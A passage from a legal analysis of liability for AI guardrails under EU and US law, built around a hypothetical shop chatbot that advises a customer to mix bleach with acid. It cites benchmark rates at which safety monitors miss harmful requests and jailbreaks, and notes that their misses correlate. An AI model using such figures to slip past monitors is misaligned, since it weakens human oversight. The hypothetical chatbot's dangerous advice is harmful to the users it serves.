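Recital 14 doesn't mention donations or paid support. A project that accepts small donations to cover hosting costs seems non-commercial, while a company that makes its money from support contracts for its own free tool probably doesn't. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exemption with more guidance on such cases, which courts may use.

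### Why the integrator answers for a volunteer's code

If volunteers publish a defective guardrail and a company builds it into a chatbot that it sells, Article 8 makes the company liable for the whole chatbot, including damage the guardrail causes. The maker of a component is normally liable too, but recital 15 exempts the volunteers because they never placed anything on the market. Section 4 of the German bill makes the same exception in its rule on components.

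An injured person therefore doesn't lose the claim just because the faulty part was free. But the integrator has nobody to share the compensation with, because Article 14 lets a company that has paid seek a contribution only from others who are liable under the directive. The integrator could try to sue the volunteers for negligence, but the liability exclusion in a licence such as Apache 2.0 would probably stop it. The German government defends concentrating liability on the manufacturer on the grounds that the manufacturer is usually best placed to avoid defects. That reasoning fits an integrator fairly well, because the integrator chooses the guardrail, sets the threshold and can test the finished chatbot before selling it.

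A business can also become a manufacturer without writing any code. It can do so by putting its own name on a product and so presenting itself as the maker, or by substantially modifying a product without the original manufacturer's consent and then supplying it or putting it into service. Changing a threshold within the documented range is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. Retraining a toxic-language guardrail to give medical clearance could well count, because it gives the product a new purpose and creates a new danger.

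Many guardrail companies are based in the United States, and when a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and any representative it has appointed in the EU are liable too. If no responsible party in the EU can be identified, the injured person can ask a distributor to name such a party or its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders. A site like PyPI isn't such a marketplace, because people download its packages for free.

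### The damage that counts

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, but others can bring the claim. A health insurer that has paid for a customer's hospital treatment may be able to recover the cost, and an organisation may sue on behalf of many injured people.

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for a guardrail meant to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for work. It covers the destruction or corruption of data only if the person does not use the data for work. Compensation includes financial losses resulting from this damage, such as medical bills and lost wages. National law determines whether it also includes pain and suffering. The old €500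 deductible for property damage disappears, and so does Germany's overall cap on a manufacturer's liability for personal injury.

Suppose a defective scanner wipes a freelance translator's laptop. She can claim for her family photographs unless she can restore them from a backup for free. She cannot claim for her translations, because data used even partly for work is excluded. If the scanner physically damaged the laptop, she could claim for that even though she uses it partly for work, because only property used exclusively for work is excluded.

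Most losses from a failed guardrail are purely financial, and the directive excludes these, much as negligence law does. Recital 24 adds that privacy violations and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, and recital 20 distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data. The Mercor contractors whose passports and interviews were reportedly stolen would therefore have no product liability claim even in the EU, though they might have a claim under data protection law.

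A person normally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear.

### Defences and the need for updates

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although the directive lets courts presume some of this. A business then escapes liability only if it proves one of the defences in Article 11.

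A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never placed the product on the market. The Bundesregierung relates this defence to goods taken from the production process against the maker's will. After an attack like the one on guardrails-ai in May 2026, a maintainer could argue that the attacker, not the company, released the malicious version. A victim could reply that the company's own product was defective because its publishing system was too easy to break into, and under Article 13 a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage. It is hard to say who would win, because the weakness was in the company's accounts, not in the code its users already had.

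The maker of a component also has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A guardrail vendor could use this defence if an integrator had set the threshold so high that the guardrail flagged almost nothing.

Normally a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that arose after it released the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence for defects caused by software, including missing safety updates, as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, even if it doesn't. A company that can still update a guardrail it sells, but stops doing so, therefore can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release.

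In German terms, this is an *Obliegenheit*, something a company must do to avoid a legal disadvantage. It falls short of a duty to publish updates because nobody can sue for a missing update alone. Under Recital 51, a manufacturer should not be liable because an owner failed to install a safety update that the manufacturer had supplied. None of this applies to volunteers whose projects are outside the directive, so they can abandon a guardrail without becoming strictly liable for harm caused by the lack of updates.

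A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A software company can use this defence unless national law removes it, because Article 11(2) limits only the defence that the defect arose later. Product Law Perspective reports, incorrectly, that the defence is unavailable for software within the manufacturer's control. However, the relevant knowledge includes what is discovered while the company still controls the product. If researchers publish a new way to bypass guardrails in 2028, a vendor that can still update its guardrail is unlikely to succeed by arguing that nobody knew about the method in 2027.

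### Disclaimers and small software companies

Article 15 prevents a contract from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person. Where the directive applies, an "as is" clause therefore has no effect against that person, even if they accepted the licence. Businesses can still agree among themselves who will ultimately bear the cost, and Article 12(2) supports one such agreement.

Under that rule, an integrator that has compensated someone can't recover the money from the maker of a defective software component if two conditions are met. The maker must have been a small or microenterprise when it put the component on the market, which generally means fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. The integrator must also have agreed by contract to waive its right to recover the money. The injured person can still sue the maker directly.

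A small vendor would be much safer with such a waiver written explicitly into a signed agreement than relying on Apache 2.0. The vendor might argue that the licence already contains one, because section 8 excludes its liability to users, but if a court regards the licence as a bare permission, the integrator hasn't agreed to anything by contract. Section 15 of the German bill has no special rule for small software makers. It divides the cost according to the circumstances, unless other provisions apply.

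### Three versions of the retailer's case

In this example, the retailer is in Germany, its chatbot went live in 2027, and a court finds the guardrail defective because it missed the question about bleach and drain cleaner.

In the first version, the retailer's own staff build the chatbot and add a guardrail that volunteers publish in their free time. The volunteers aren't liable under the directive. The retailer is probably strictly liable for the customer's lung injury, even though it never sold any software. Article 4 treats a business that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and the retailer has put the chatbot to commercial use. The company behind the language model may also be liable if the dangerous answer makes its model a defective component.

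In the second version, the staff use the free edition of a guardrail whose maker also sells a paid one. If the court treats the free edition as commercial supply, the guardrail company and the retailer are both liable, and the customer can demand the full amount from either. The company can't rely on its disclaimer against him. It might rely on it when the retailer asks it to share the cost, although German law on standard terms could weaken the disclaimer. The customer is better off in this version because he can sue the guardrail company if the retailer is insolvent.

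In the third version, the original case, the retailer buys the finished chatbot from the integrator. The integrator is the manufacturer and is responsible for the chatbot's guardrail. The retailer is not liable as a manufacturer merely for using the chatbot, but it risks that liability if it presents the chatbot under its own name as its own creation. The retailer may still be liable for negligence or breach of contract, since the directive does not affect those claims.

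The small company that maintains the guardrail in the original case is less clearly exempt. It charges nothing and has no paid edition, but it isn't a non-profit, so it can't rely on the general presumption in recital 14. It is probably exempt unless the customer can show that the company had a business purpose, such as collecting users' details for a product the company plans to sell. The volunteer who contributed the check for household advice is exempt whether or not the company is.

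In all three versions, the court may reduce the customer's compensation if he was partly at fault, for instance by ignoring a clear warning on the bottle against mixing the cleaner with bleach.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have made claims based on fault, such as negligence, easier to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and formally did so later that year.

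The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems they had supplied or used. It would also have helped claimants link a company's fault to what its AI system did. A claimant would have had to show that the company had breached a legal duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, that the breach had probably influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one, and that this output or failure had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the fault had led to the output or failure, unless the company proved otherwise. A guardrail that gives no warning is an example of a failure to produce an output.

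An ordinary shop's chatbot would probably not have been a high-risk system. The presumption would then have applied only if the court thought the link would be excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

The proposal would have mattered most to people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Companies could have used it, and so could people with privacy or purely financial losses, wherever national law allowed compensation for such losses. National law would still have decided whether the developer of a free tool owed a duty of care. Without the proposal, a business that loses money because of a faulty guardrail has to prove fault and causation under its own country's ordinary rules.

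## When a tool that misses some attacks is defective, and what its failure caused

Even under strict product liability, the customer who inhaled chlorine has to prove that the guardrail was defective and that the defect caused his injury. Both are difficult. Every guardrail lets some harmful messages through, so one miss doesn't prove a defect. The guardrail also didn't create the danger, because the advice to mix bleach and acid came from the chatbot.

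### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so it doesn't matter that the customer had never heard of the guardrail. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and which other products they would use with it.

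If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", Article 7(2)(i) requires the court to take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. Recital 33 gives a smoke alarm as an example. The article treats this failure as one circumstance among several. A claimant might argue that every miss is a defect, but that reading would make every guardrail on the market defective.

A more realistic argument has three premises. The first is that the guardrail was meant to prevent this kind of harm. This is fairly easy to show for the retailer's guardrail, which has a check for dangerous household advice, but it would be much harder for a guardrail that only checks for insults.

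The second premise is that people could expect the tool to catch a message like this one. The customer asked in plain words about two ordinary products, so his case is stronger than it would be if an expert had disguised the message. Publishing the tool's miss rate may lower expectations a little, but under recital 31 a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The third premise is that the failure happened in foreseeable use. The integrator left the check at its default threshold, which a maker can hardly call unforeseeable.

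The customer may not need this argument if he sues the integrator, which is liable for the whole chatbot. He can argue that a shop's chatbot is defective if it recommends mixing bleach with acid, whatever its guardrail did. The guardrail's quality matters mainly if he sues a company that supplied it commercially.

Article 7(3) adds that a product isn't defective solely because a better one exists or comes out later. The directive doesn't require the claimant to propose a better design, but courts will probably ask what the maker could have done. In 2009, under the earlier product liability rules, Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a driver who blamed a stroke on side airbags that had fired when the car hit potholes. The court held that a maker must take the safety measures that are technically possible and reasonable when it puts the product on the market, and that what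 is reasonable depends on the size of the danger, the cost and the effect on the product's usefulness. A guardrail's maker has a similar problem, because making a guardrail more sensitive also makes it react more often when it shouldn't.

### The two American tests

US law separates manufacturing defects from design defects. An item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, as a guardrail would if a damaged file made it approve every message. An attack missed at the default threshold raises the question of whether the design is defective, because every copy of the tool would normally miss the same attack.

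Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a collision pushed a car's wheel into the floor and broke the driver's ankles. The California Supreme Court held that jurors may use this test only when they know from everyday experience how safely the product should perform, and that the behaviour of a car's parts in such a crash was too technical for it. The test therefore suits a claim about the chatbot much better than one about the guardrail, because ordinary people know that a shop shouldn't recommend making chlorine gas, but not how many harmful messages in 1,000 a guardrail should catch.

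The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The version in the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) requires the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, although some states don't. Against the maker of a guardrail, the argument has four premises:

1. The risk was foreseeable. A maker that includes a check for household advice can foresee questions about bleach.
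2. Another design would have reduced the risk. The claimant might propose a rule that flags any message naming two cleaning products, and can show that the rule catches the customer's question.
3. That design was reasonable, considering its cost, its speed and the harmless messages it would block. This rule would be cheap and would affect few customers.
4. Without that design, the guardrail was not reasonably safe. The maker might reply that nobody can write a separate rule for every danger in a household, so the claimant needs to show that this danger was common or serious enough to deserve one.

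California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This helps the claimant when the maker has all the test results.

### Measured miss and false alarm rates

Expectations should bear some relation to what current guardrails can do. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including general language models instructed to act as guardrails. The test of requests used 1,400 prompts, 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm and 300 harmless ones. The test of answers used 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless prompt-answer pairs. The table gives the results, averaged over five runs of each test, for seven guardrails whose weights anyone can download.

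| Guardrail | Harmful requests missed | False alarms on requests | Harmful answers missed | False alarms on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 5.1% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 6.9% | 0.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7.1% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| WildGuard | 7.5% | 0.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 11.0% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 29.6% | 2.0% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
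| ShieldGemma 2B | 81.7% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |

False alarms may be more common than the measured rates suggest. The test used only 300 harmless prompts, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, or about 13,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. The test also excluded borderline content and real traffic.

A good score on this test wouldn't show that a guardrail can protect the retailer's customer. The closest category, physical harm, covers violence, weapons and instructions for injuring people, but the customer asked an innocent question and got a dangerous answer. Waibl and colleagues didn't check whether harmful answers were factually correct, because they think guardrails should judge intent and type of content, not accuracy. The maker of the retailer's guardrail included a check for bad cleaning advice, so it can't argue, as the maker of a general-purpose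 guardrail fairly could, that its product isn't meant to correct such advice.

Results also vary a lot between tests. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) drew about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of several public test sets. On the six sets used for guardrails, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it missed most of the harmful items in one of the broader sets. Those misses are weak evidence of a defect if its documentation makes that limit clear, but they would be much stronger evidence against a seller that advertised the model as a filter for all types of harm.

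A guardrail can perform well at one task and badly at a related one. PIGuard, which detects attacks on language models, missed 7.9% of prompt injections in BELLS-O and raised false alarms on 0.3% of harmless prompts. On jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, it missed 27.3% and flagged 58.5% of harmless prompts written in a similar style. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), written by the developers of another guardrail, reports that its false alarm rate for answers was 4.3% on one test set and 56.3% on another. An expert who tells a court that a guardrail has "a 4% false alarm rate" should therefore have to specify which messages it was tested on.

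### One million messages

Most benchmarks contain a much higher share of harmful messages than a shop receives, so a flagged message is less likely to be harmful in the shop than on the benchmark. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 messages are harmful, and that its guardrail misses 5% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones.

The guardrail catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful messages and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, or 9,990. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags, about 8.7%, are correct. A guardrail can therefore catch 95% of harmful messages even when more than 90% of its flags are wrong.

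*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a small request-checking guardrail missed 9.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. On the benchmark, 91.8% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates, only about 2% would be correct if one request in 1,000 were harmful.

A company can move the threshold to reduce either error, but this normally increases the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows are invented settings of the same guardrail.

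| Setting | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Harmful messages let through | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 15% | 0.2% | 150 | 1,998 | 29.8% |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Stricter | 2% | 5% | 20 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

Going from the looser to the middle setting catches 100 more harmful messages but adds 7,992 false alarms, or about 80 for each extra catch. Going from the middle to the stricter setting catches only 30 more and adds 1,332 false alarms for each. If staff spend three minutes on each flagged customer, the middle setting takes about 547 hours of staff time and the stricter one about 2,547.

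Hu gives a formula for comparing such settings:

cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

π is the share of messages that are harmful, and λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If π is one in 1,000, the stricter setting is better than the middle one only if λ is above 1,332. Suppose a false alarm costs €2 and one miss in 100 leads to an injury costing €50,000. The average miss then costs €500, so λ is 250 and the middle setting is best. If one miss in ten leads to such an injury, λ is 2,500 and the retailer should choose the stricter setting.

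The risk-utility test involves roughly this weighing, although a court would rarely have such neat numbers. Using one threshold for every topic may also be a poor design, because a shop could reasonably accept many false alarms on questions about mixing chemicals but very few on rude language.

### A better design or only a different threshold

After an injury, a claimant can nearly always find a setting that would have caught the attacker's message. That doesn't prove a better design existed, because the same setting might have blocked thousands of other customers.

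Qwen3Guard, for example, can label a message "controversial", which counts as harmful in its strict mode but not in its loose mode. *RealGuard* (2026) reports tests on requests in which the 4-billion-parameter version missed 5.4% of harmful requests in strict mode and 21.7% in loose mode. Yet its accuracy was higher in loose mode (91.3%) than in strict mode (85.7%), so loose mode must have raised far fewer false alarms.

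On BELLS-O, by contrast, strict mode would look to a court like an improvement with no drawback. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 5.1% of harmful requests in strict mode and would have missed 17.7% in loose mode. Strict mode also produced no false alarms, probably because the harmless prompts in BELLS-O are so clearly harmless. Each side in a lawsuit could pick the test that suits it, so the court should ask for one that resembles the chatbot's actual messages.

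More training doesn't necessarily remove the trade-off. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* went through six rounds of added training data and one change to its training objective. Repeatedly, when it caught more disguised harmful requests, it also blocked more harmless ones that looked similar, or when it blocked fewer harmless requests, it missed more harmful ones.

A fair comparison holds either the rate of missed attacks or the rate of false alarms fixed. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven safety monitors so that each flagged 1% of the same 10,000 harmless prompts, and compared how many harmful requests they caught. If a claimant's alternative misses fewer harmful messages at the same false alarm rate, without being much slower or more expensive, it is better. It must also have been available at the relevant time, so a model from 2028 is weak evidence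 of what a maker should have released in 2027 and could no longer update. The narrow rule about two cleaning products avoids most of these arguments because it does not change the general threshold.

### What would have happened otherwise

A claimant normally has to show that the injury wouldn't have happened without the defect. Whether they can depends on what the court assumes would have been there instead of the defective guardrail.

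In a defect claim, the court should usually compare what happened with what would have happened if the product had not had the defect. If the court instead imagines no guardrail at all, the defect changed nothing, because the customer would have received the same advice. By that reasoning, the maker of a smoke alarm that never sounds could defend itself by arguing that the fire would also have burned in a house without an alarm. The comparison with no guardrail can matter, however, when someone claims that a careless volunteer service increased the risk.

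A comparison with another product matters when better information would have led the buyer to choose that product. In *Laaperi v. Sears, Roebuck* (1986), a short circuit both cut power to a smoke detector and started a fire that killed three children. The detector had no other fault. A US appeals court upheld liability because the seller and the maker hadn't warned the children's father about this danger, and the jury could infer that a warning would have led him to get a battery-powered detector. An integrator could similarly argue that it would have chosen a different guardrail if the maker had disclosed a known weakness.

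Whether a sound guardrail would have stopped a particular message can be a matter of probability, because sound guardrails miss messages too. Suppose a defective guardrail misses 30 of 100 harmful messages and a sound one would miss only 10, all among the same 30. The sound guardrail would have stopped 20 of the 30 messages that got through, so the defect more likely than not made the difference for any one of them. That meets the usual standard of proof in US and English civil courts. If the defective guardrail missed only 15, the sound one would have stopped 5 of those, and the claimant would fail. On these assumptions, the claimant can succeed only if the defect more than doubles the miss rate.

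The result changes if the two guardrails' misses are unrelated. The sound guardrail would then have caught 90% of what the defective one missed, and the claimant would win easily. But Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict, so a court shouldn't assume that the sound guardrail would have caught the message. If somebody kept the message, they can run it through the sound guardrail to find out.

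A miss also matters only if the language model answers the request. Karne found that every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. An ordinary miss rate counts catching a request the model would have refused anyway as a full success, so it can understate how often monitors miss the dangerous requests, which are the ones the model answers.

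Finally, the customer must have been willing to follow the advice he would have received. If the guardrail had worked, he would have seen a message referring him to a member of staff. He asked before pouring anything in, which suggests he would have waited, and a competent employee would have told him not to mix the two products. A defendant would have a better argument if he had poured the acid in before the answer arrived.

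### Injuries that a sound design would have reduced

In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove the steering column into a driver's head. A US appeals court held that the maker had to take reasonable care to design the car so that foreseeable collisions did less harm, rejecting the argument that car makers weren't responsible for injuries in collisions they hadn't caused. The maker was liable only for the injury beyond what the collision would have caused with a sound design.

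This reasoning fits a guardrail quite well. The chatbot's dangerous answer is like the collision, and the guardrail is like the part of the car that should have protected the driver. A maker that sells protection against bad answers can't avoid liability just by showing that it didn't write the answer.

Usually a guardrail would have prevented the whole injury or none of it. But suppose the customer had mixed the products before asking, and the chatbot told him to stay in the room and keep stirring. A sound guardrail would have blocked that answer, and he would have breathed the gas for one minute instead of ten. The defective guardrail's maker should then pay only for the damage the extra nine minutes did to his lungs.

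Doctors may be unable to say how much of the damage came from the first minute. In *Huddell v. Levin* (1976), a US appeals court required the claimant to prove what injuries would have remained with a safer design. In *Mitchell v. Volkswagenwerk* (1982), another appeals court refused to require this for an injury that couldn't be divided. Under the Restatement (Third), once the claimant proves that the defect substantially increased the harm, the maker is liable for all of it if nobody can separate the harm the defect added from the rest.

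### A guardrail that replaced a better safeguard

The argument about causation is different if the retailer replaced a better safeguard with the guardrail. Suppose its staff used to review every answer about chemicals and stopped 95 of every 100 dangerous ones, while the guardrail stops 80. The number that get through rises from 5 to 20. The customer was probably worse off even than with no guardrail, because the staff would then have continued their reviews.

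Missing some attacks doesn't make the guardrail defective. Stopping 80 of 100 might be as much as anyone could expect from a free tool, in which case the retailer caused the loss by relying on it too heavily. The maker is in a weaker position if it told shops they could stop reviewing answers by hand, because its presentation of the tool then raised the level of safety people could expect, and it could foresee that shops would drop the reviews.

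A retailer that never reviewed answers can't claim that the guardrail replaced anything. It would have to rely on the comparison with a sound guardrail or show that it would have bought a different one.

If the guardrail was defective and its maker is liable under the directive, then under Article 13's rule on third parties, the retailer's decision to stop the reviews doesn't reduce what the maker owes the customer.

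### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The customer knows what the chatbot told him but not what happened inside it. Article 9 lets him ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once he has made his claim plausible. A screenshot of the chat, a receipt for the drain cleaner and his hospital records would probably be enough to make it plausible.

The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The order could cover test results, threshold settings, earlier complaints and the log of the conversation. Under recital 42, it can also require the company to compile new documents from what it has, such as a list of similar messages that the guardrail missed. The company can ask for evidence too, such as the customer's other messages from that day.

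Article 9 applies only between the parties to the lawsuit. If the customer sues only the integrator, national law determines whether he can get records from the company behind the language model or the volunteer who wrote the check.

Article 10 also makes the customer's case easier to prove. The court presumes a defect in three situations:

- The defendant doesn't disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
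- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. Recital 46 includes products that lack a means of logging where the law requires one. The security rules in the Cyber Resilience Act could matter here if an attacker caused the damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The European Union's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

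The third situation may help the customer against the integrator, since recommending that someone mix bleach and acid looks like an obvious malfunction of the retailer's chatbot. It helps less against the maker of the guardrail, because guardrails normally miss an occasional message. The EU AI Act's rule on automatic logging probably doesn't help, because it applies to high-risk systems and the retailer's chatbot probably isn't one.

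If the customer establishes that the tool is defective and that the damage is typical of that defect, Article 10(3) presumes that the defect caused the damage. For example, lung injury is typical of advice that produces chlorine gas when followed.

Under Article 10(4), if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. Recital 48 lists machine learning as one source of complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. This lower standard could help claimants significantly in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

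### The logs that would settle the retailer's case

The most useful record would contain the customer's question, the chatbot's answer, the versions of the model and the guardrail, the guardrail's threshold, its score for each message, and what the software did next. These entries would support different claims.

If there is no score, the guardrail may never have received the message, or it may have timed out and the integrator's software may have shown the answer anyway. That would point to a fault in the integrator's work rather than in the guardrail, as would the chatbot displaying an answer that the guardrail had flagged.

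Suppose instead that the guardrail flags anything scoring 0.5 or more, and that it scored the dangerous answer 0.48. The dispute would then be about the threshold, and the parties would need to know how many harmless messages a threshold of 0.45 would have blocked. A score of 0.03 would suggest that the check had barely detected the danger, and no reasonable threshold would have helped. The customer would then need to propose a different rule or model.

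An expert who has the exact text of both messages could rerun them through the same version, then through the next release and several rival guardrails. Some general language models give different verdicts on different runs, so the expert should repeat the test and report all the results. If five comparable guardrails catch the answer every time, that is good evidence of what people could expect from a guardrail and of what a sound one would have done.

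The guardrail's own explanation is a poor substitute for this test. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, asked 18 guardrail models to quote the words that justified their verdicts. The best model was usually right about whether a text was safe, but its quotations scored about 12 to 15 out of 100 for how closely they matched the evidence annotators had selected.

Chat logs contain personal data, so a company can't keep everything indefinitely. But the customer has three years to sue, and an integrator that deletes its logs after 30 days may have nothing left to disclose when he does. The missing log wouldn't automatically create a presumption against the integrator, because a company can't hand over a log it no longer has. It would, however, make the customer's case harder to prove, which helps him seek a presumption under Article 10(4), and leave the integrator with little evidence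 to rebut it.

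## What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires of free tools

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity duties for those who supply software and connected devices in the EU, and national authorities enforce them with orders and fines. It gives nobody a right to compensation when a company breaks it. Recital 31 of the act (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) describes the new Product Liability Directive as complementary. The act requires manufacturers to supply security updates, and under the directive they can be liable if those updates are missing.

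A free tool maintainer's duties depend on its role. A manufacturer has the full set of duties, an open-source software steward has a much shorter list, and anyone else has none. The Commission published guidance on these roles on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding (European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*), but enforcement authorities will probably look to it, according to the law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The March 2026 draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), includes many worked open-source examples. The final text keeps the draft's main tests, judging by the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

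### Open source code and control of releases

The act defines open-source software much as the Product Liability Directive does. The software must have an open licence, and its source code must be "openly shared". A company that licenses a guardrail under Apache 2.0 but shows the code only to paying customers meets only the first condition, so it gets none of the act's concessions. Llama Guard 4 probably fails the licence condition because Meta restricts its use. Industry thought the draft guidance interpreted "openly shared" too narrowly. The final guidance accepts common ways of sharing code "upstream", in the original project, or "downstream", in versions built from it, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*.

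The act covers source code as well as finished programs, so a company that sells its guardrail as source code is responsible for that code. In a nonbinding footnote to the draft, the European Commission takes the view that code by itself is not a product under the Product Liability Directive. The footnote gives some support to the awkward argument that a guardrail written in Python falls outside the directive, but it doesn't distinguish code that people read from code that they run.

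People who contribute code to an open-source project that isn't under their responsibility have no duties under the act. In the Commission's view, a project is under the responsibility of whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Permission to change the code is not enough. The volunteer who wrote the check for household advice in the retailer's guardrail therefore has no duties, even if the check works poorly. A public host such as PyPI doesn't place a package on the market merely by storing it.

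### When a free tool is on the market

A maintainer that controls an open-source tool is its manufacturer if it places the tool on the EU market, which means supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity. Under recital 18, supplying open-source software isn't a commercial activity if the maker doesn't monetise it. The table shows how the tests in the European Commission's draft apply to safety tools.

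| What the maintainer does | Normally not on the market | On the market |
|---|---|---|
| Charges a price | A free edition offered next to a paid one | The paid edition, or a tool with paid features |
| Processes personal data | Uses crash reports only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability | Makes users hand over data for advertising before they can use the tool |
| Offers support | Sells optional training for a tool that anyone can download | Sells an edition that includes technical assistance |
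| Accepts donations | Links to a donation page | Keeps security updates for donors |
| Earns money elsewhere | Publishes a library that it also builds into its own paid product | Publishes a free application through which users buy extra services |

The Commission's draft is more lenient about donations and support than parts of the act are. Recital 15 lists donations that exceed a product's costs and support priced above actual cost as signs of commercial activity. Under the draft, a donation link doesn't show an intention to profit even if the donations exceed the costs, and optional support doesn't count as a sign of commercial activity if people can get the tool without buying it. An individual's costs can include reasonable living expenses. *Open source projects* (2025), a community FAQ from the ORC Working Group, shows that open-source developers had been waiting for an answer on paid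 working hours.

The generous reading seems right for a tool that really is free, because the customer pays only for help. A court that gave recital 15 more weight could still treat a volunteer with a profitable consultancy as a manufacturer.

It doesn't matter who paid for the development. If the integrator pays a volunteer to add a check for cleaning products, and the volunteer publishes it for everyone, that payment alone doesn't make either of them the guardrail's manufacturer. A non-profit can earn money from its software, as long as it spends what is left after costs on its non-profit aims. The European Commission gives the example of a free browser that earns money from search engines.

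### Who may be a steward

An organisation that controls an open-source tool without placing it on the market may be the tool's steward. Under Article 3(14), a steward is a legal person, such as a company or foundation, that systematically gives lasting support to specific open-source software intended for commercial activities and ensures its viability. An individual can't be a steward. A tool counts as intended for commercial activities if, for example, companies that build it into their products regularly contribute code or money. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the final guidance doesn't clearly exempt organisations that give only incidental support.

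The guidance treats a company's free and paid editions as different products, even if their code is almost identical. The company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and has a steward's duties for the free one. An individual who offers both editions has no duties for the free one.

The act itself is less clear, because its language versions conflict and all 24 have equal legal force. In English, a steward is a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which could bar a company that makes any product at all. OSADL, an association of companies that use open-source software in industry, reads it that way in *What are "Open Source Stewards" in the scope of the CRA?*. The French text has "autre que le fabricant" ("other than the manufacturer"), which seems to exclude only the manufacturer of the supported software. In *Cyber Resilience Act*, an article on a French free-software site, Fermigier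 (2026) objects that the guidance goes further than either version, since it lets one company be both manufacturer and steward of the same software.

That objection depends on treating the two editions as one product. If they are two products, the French wording allows one company to hold both roles. When language versions conflict, the Court of Justice usually looks at the purpose and structure of the law. Here, both favour the guidance, at least for clearly different products. Recital 19 expressly includes organisations that publish open-source software in a business context. If selling one product disqualified a company from being the steward of another, many free tools from established companies would have neither a manufacturer nor a steward.

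The case for exempting a free guardrail from a manufacturer's duties is weaker when the paid edition is nearly identical. A court could decide that the free edition is part of the same business and impose those duties for both. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

The Commission's draft guidance also applies only to the Cyber Resilience Act. A free edition that has no manufacturer's duties under that act may still count as a product under the Product Liability Directive.

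### A volunteer's scanner, a foundation's project, a free edition and an online service

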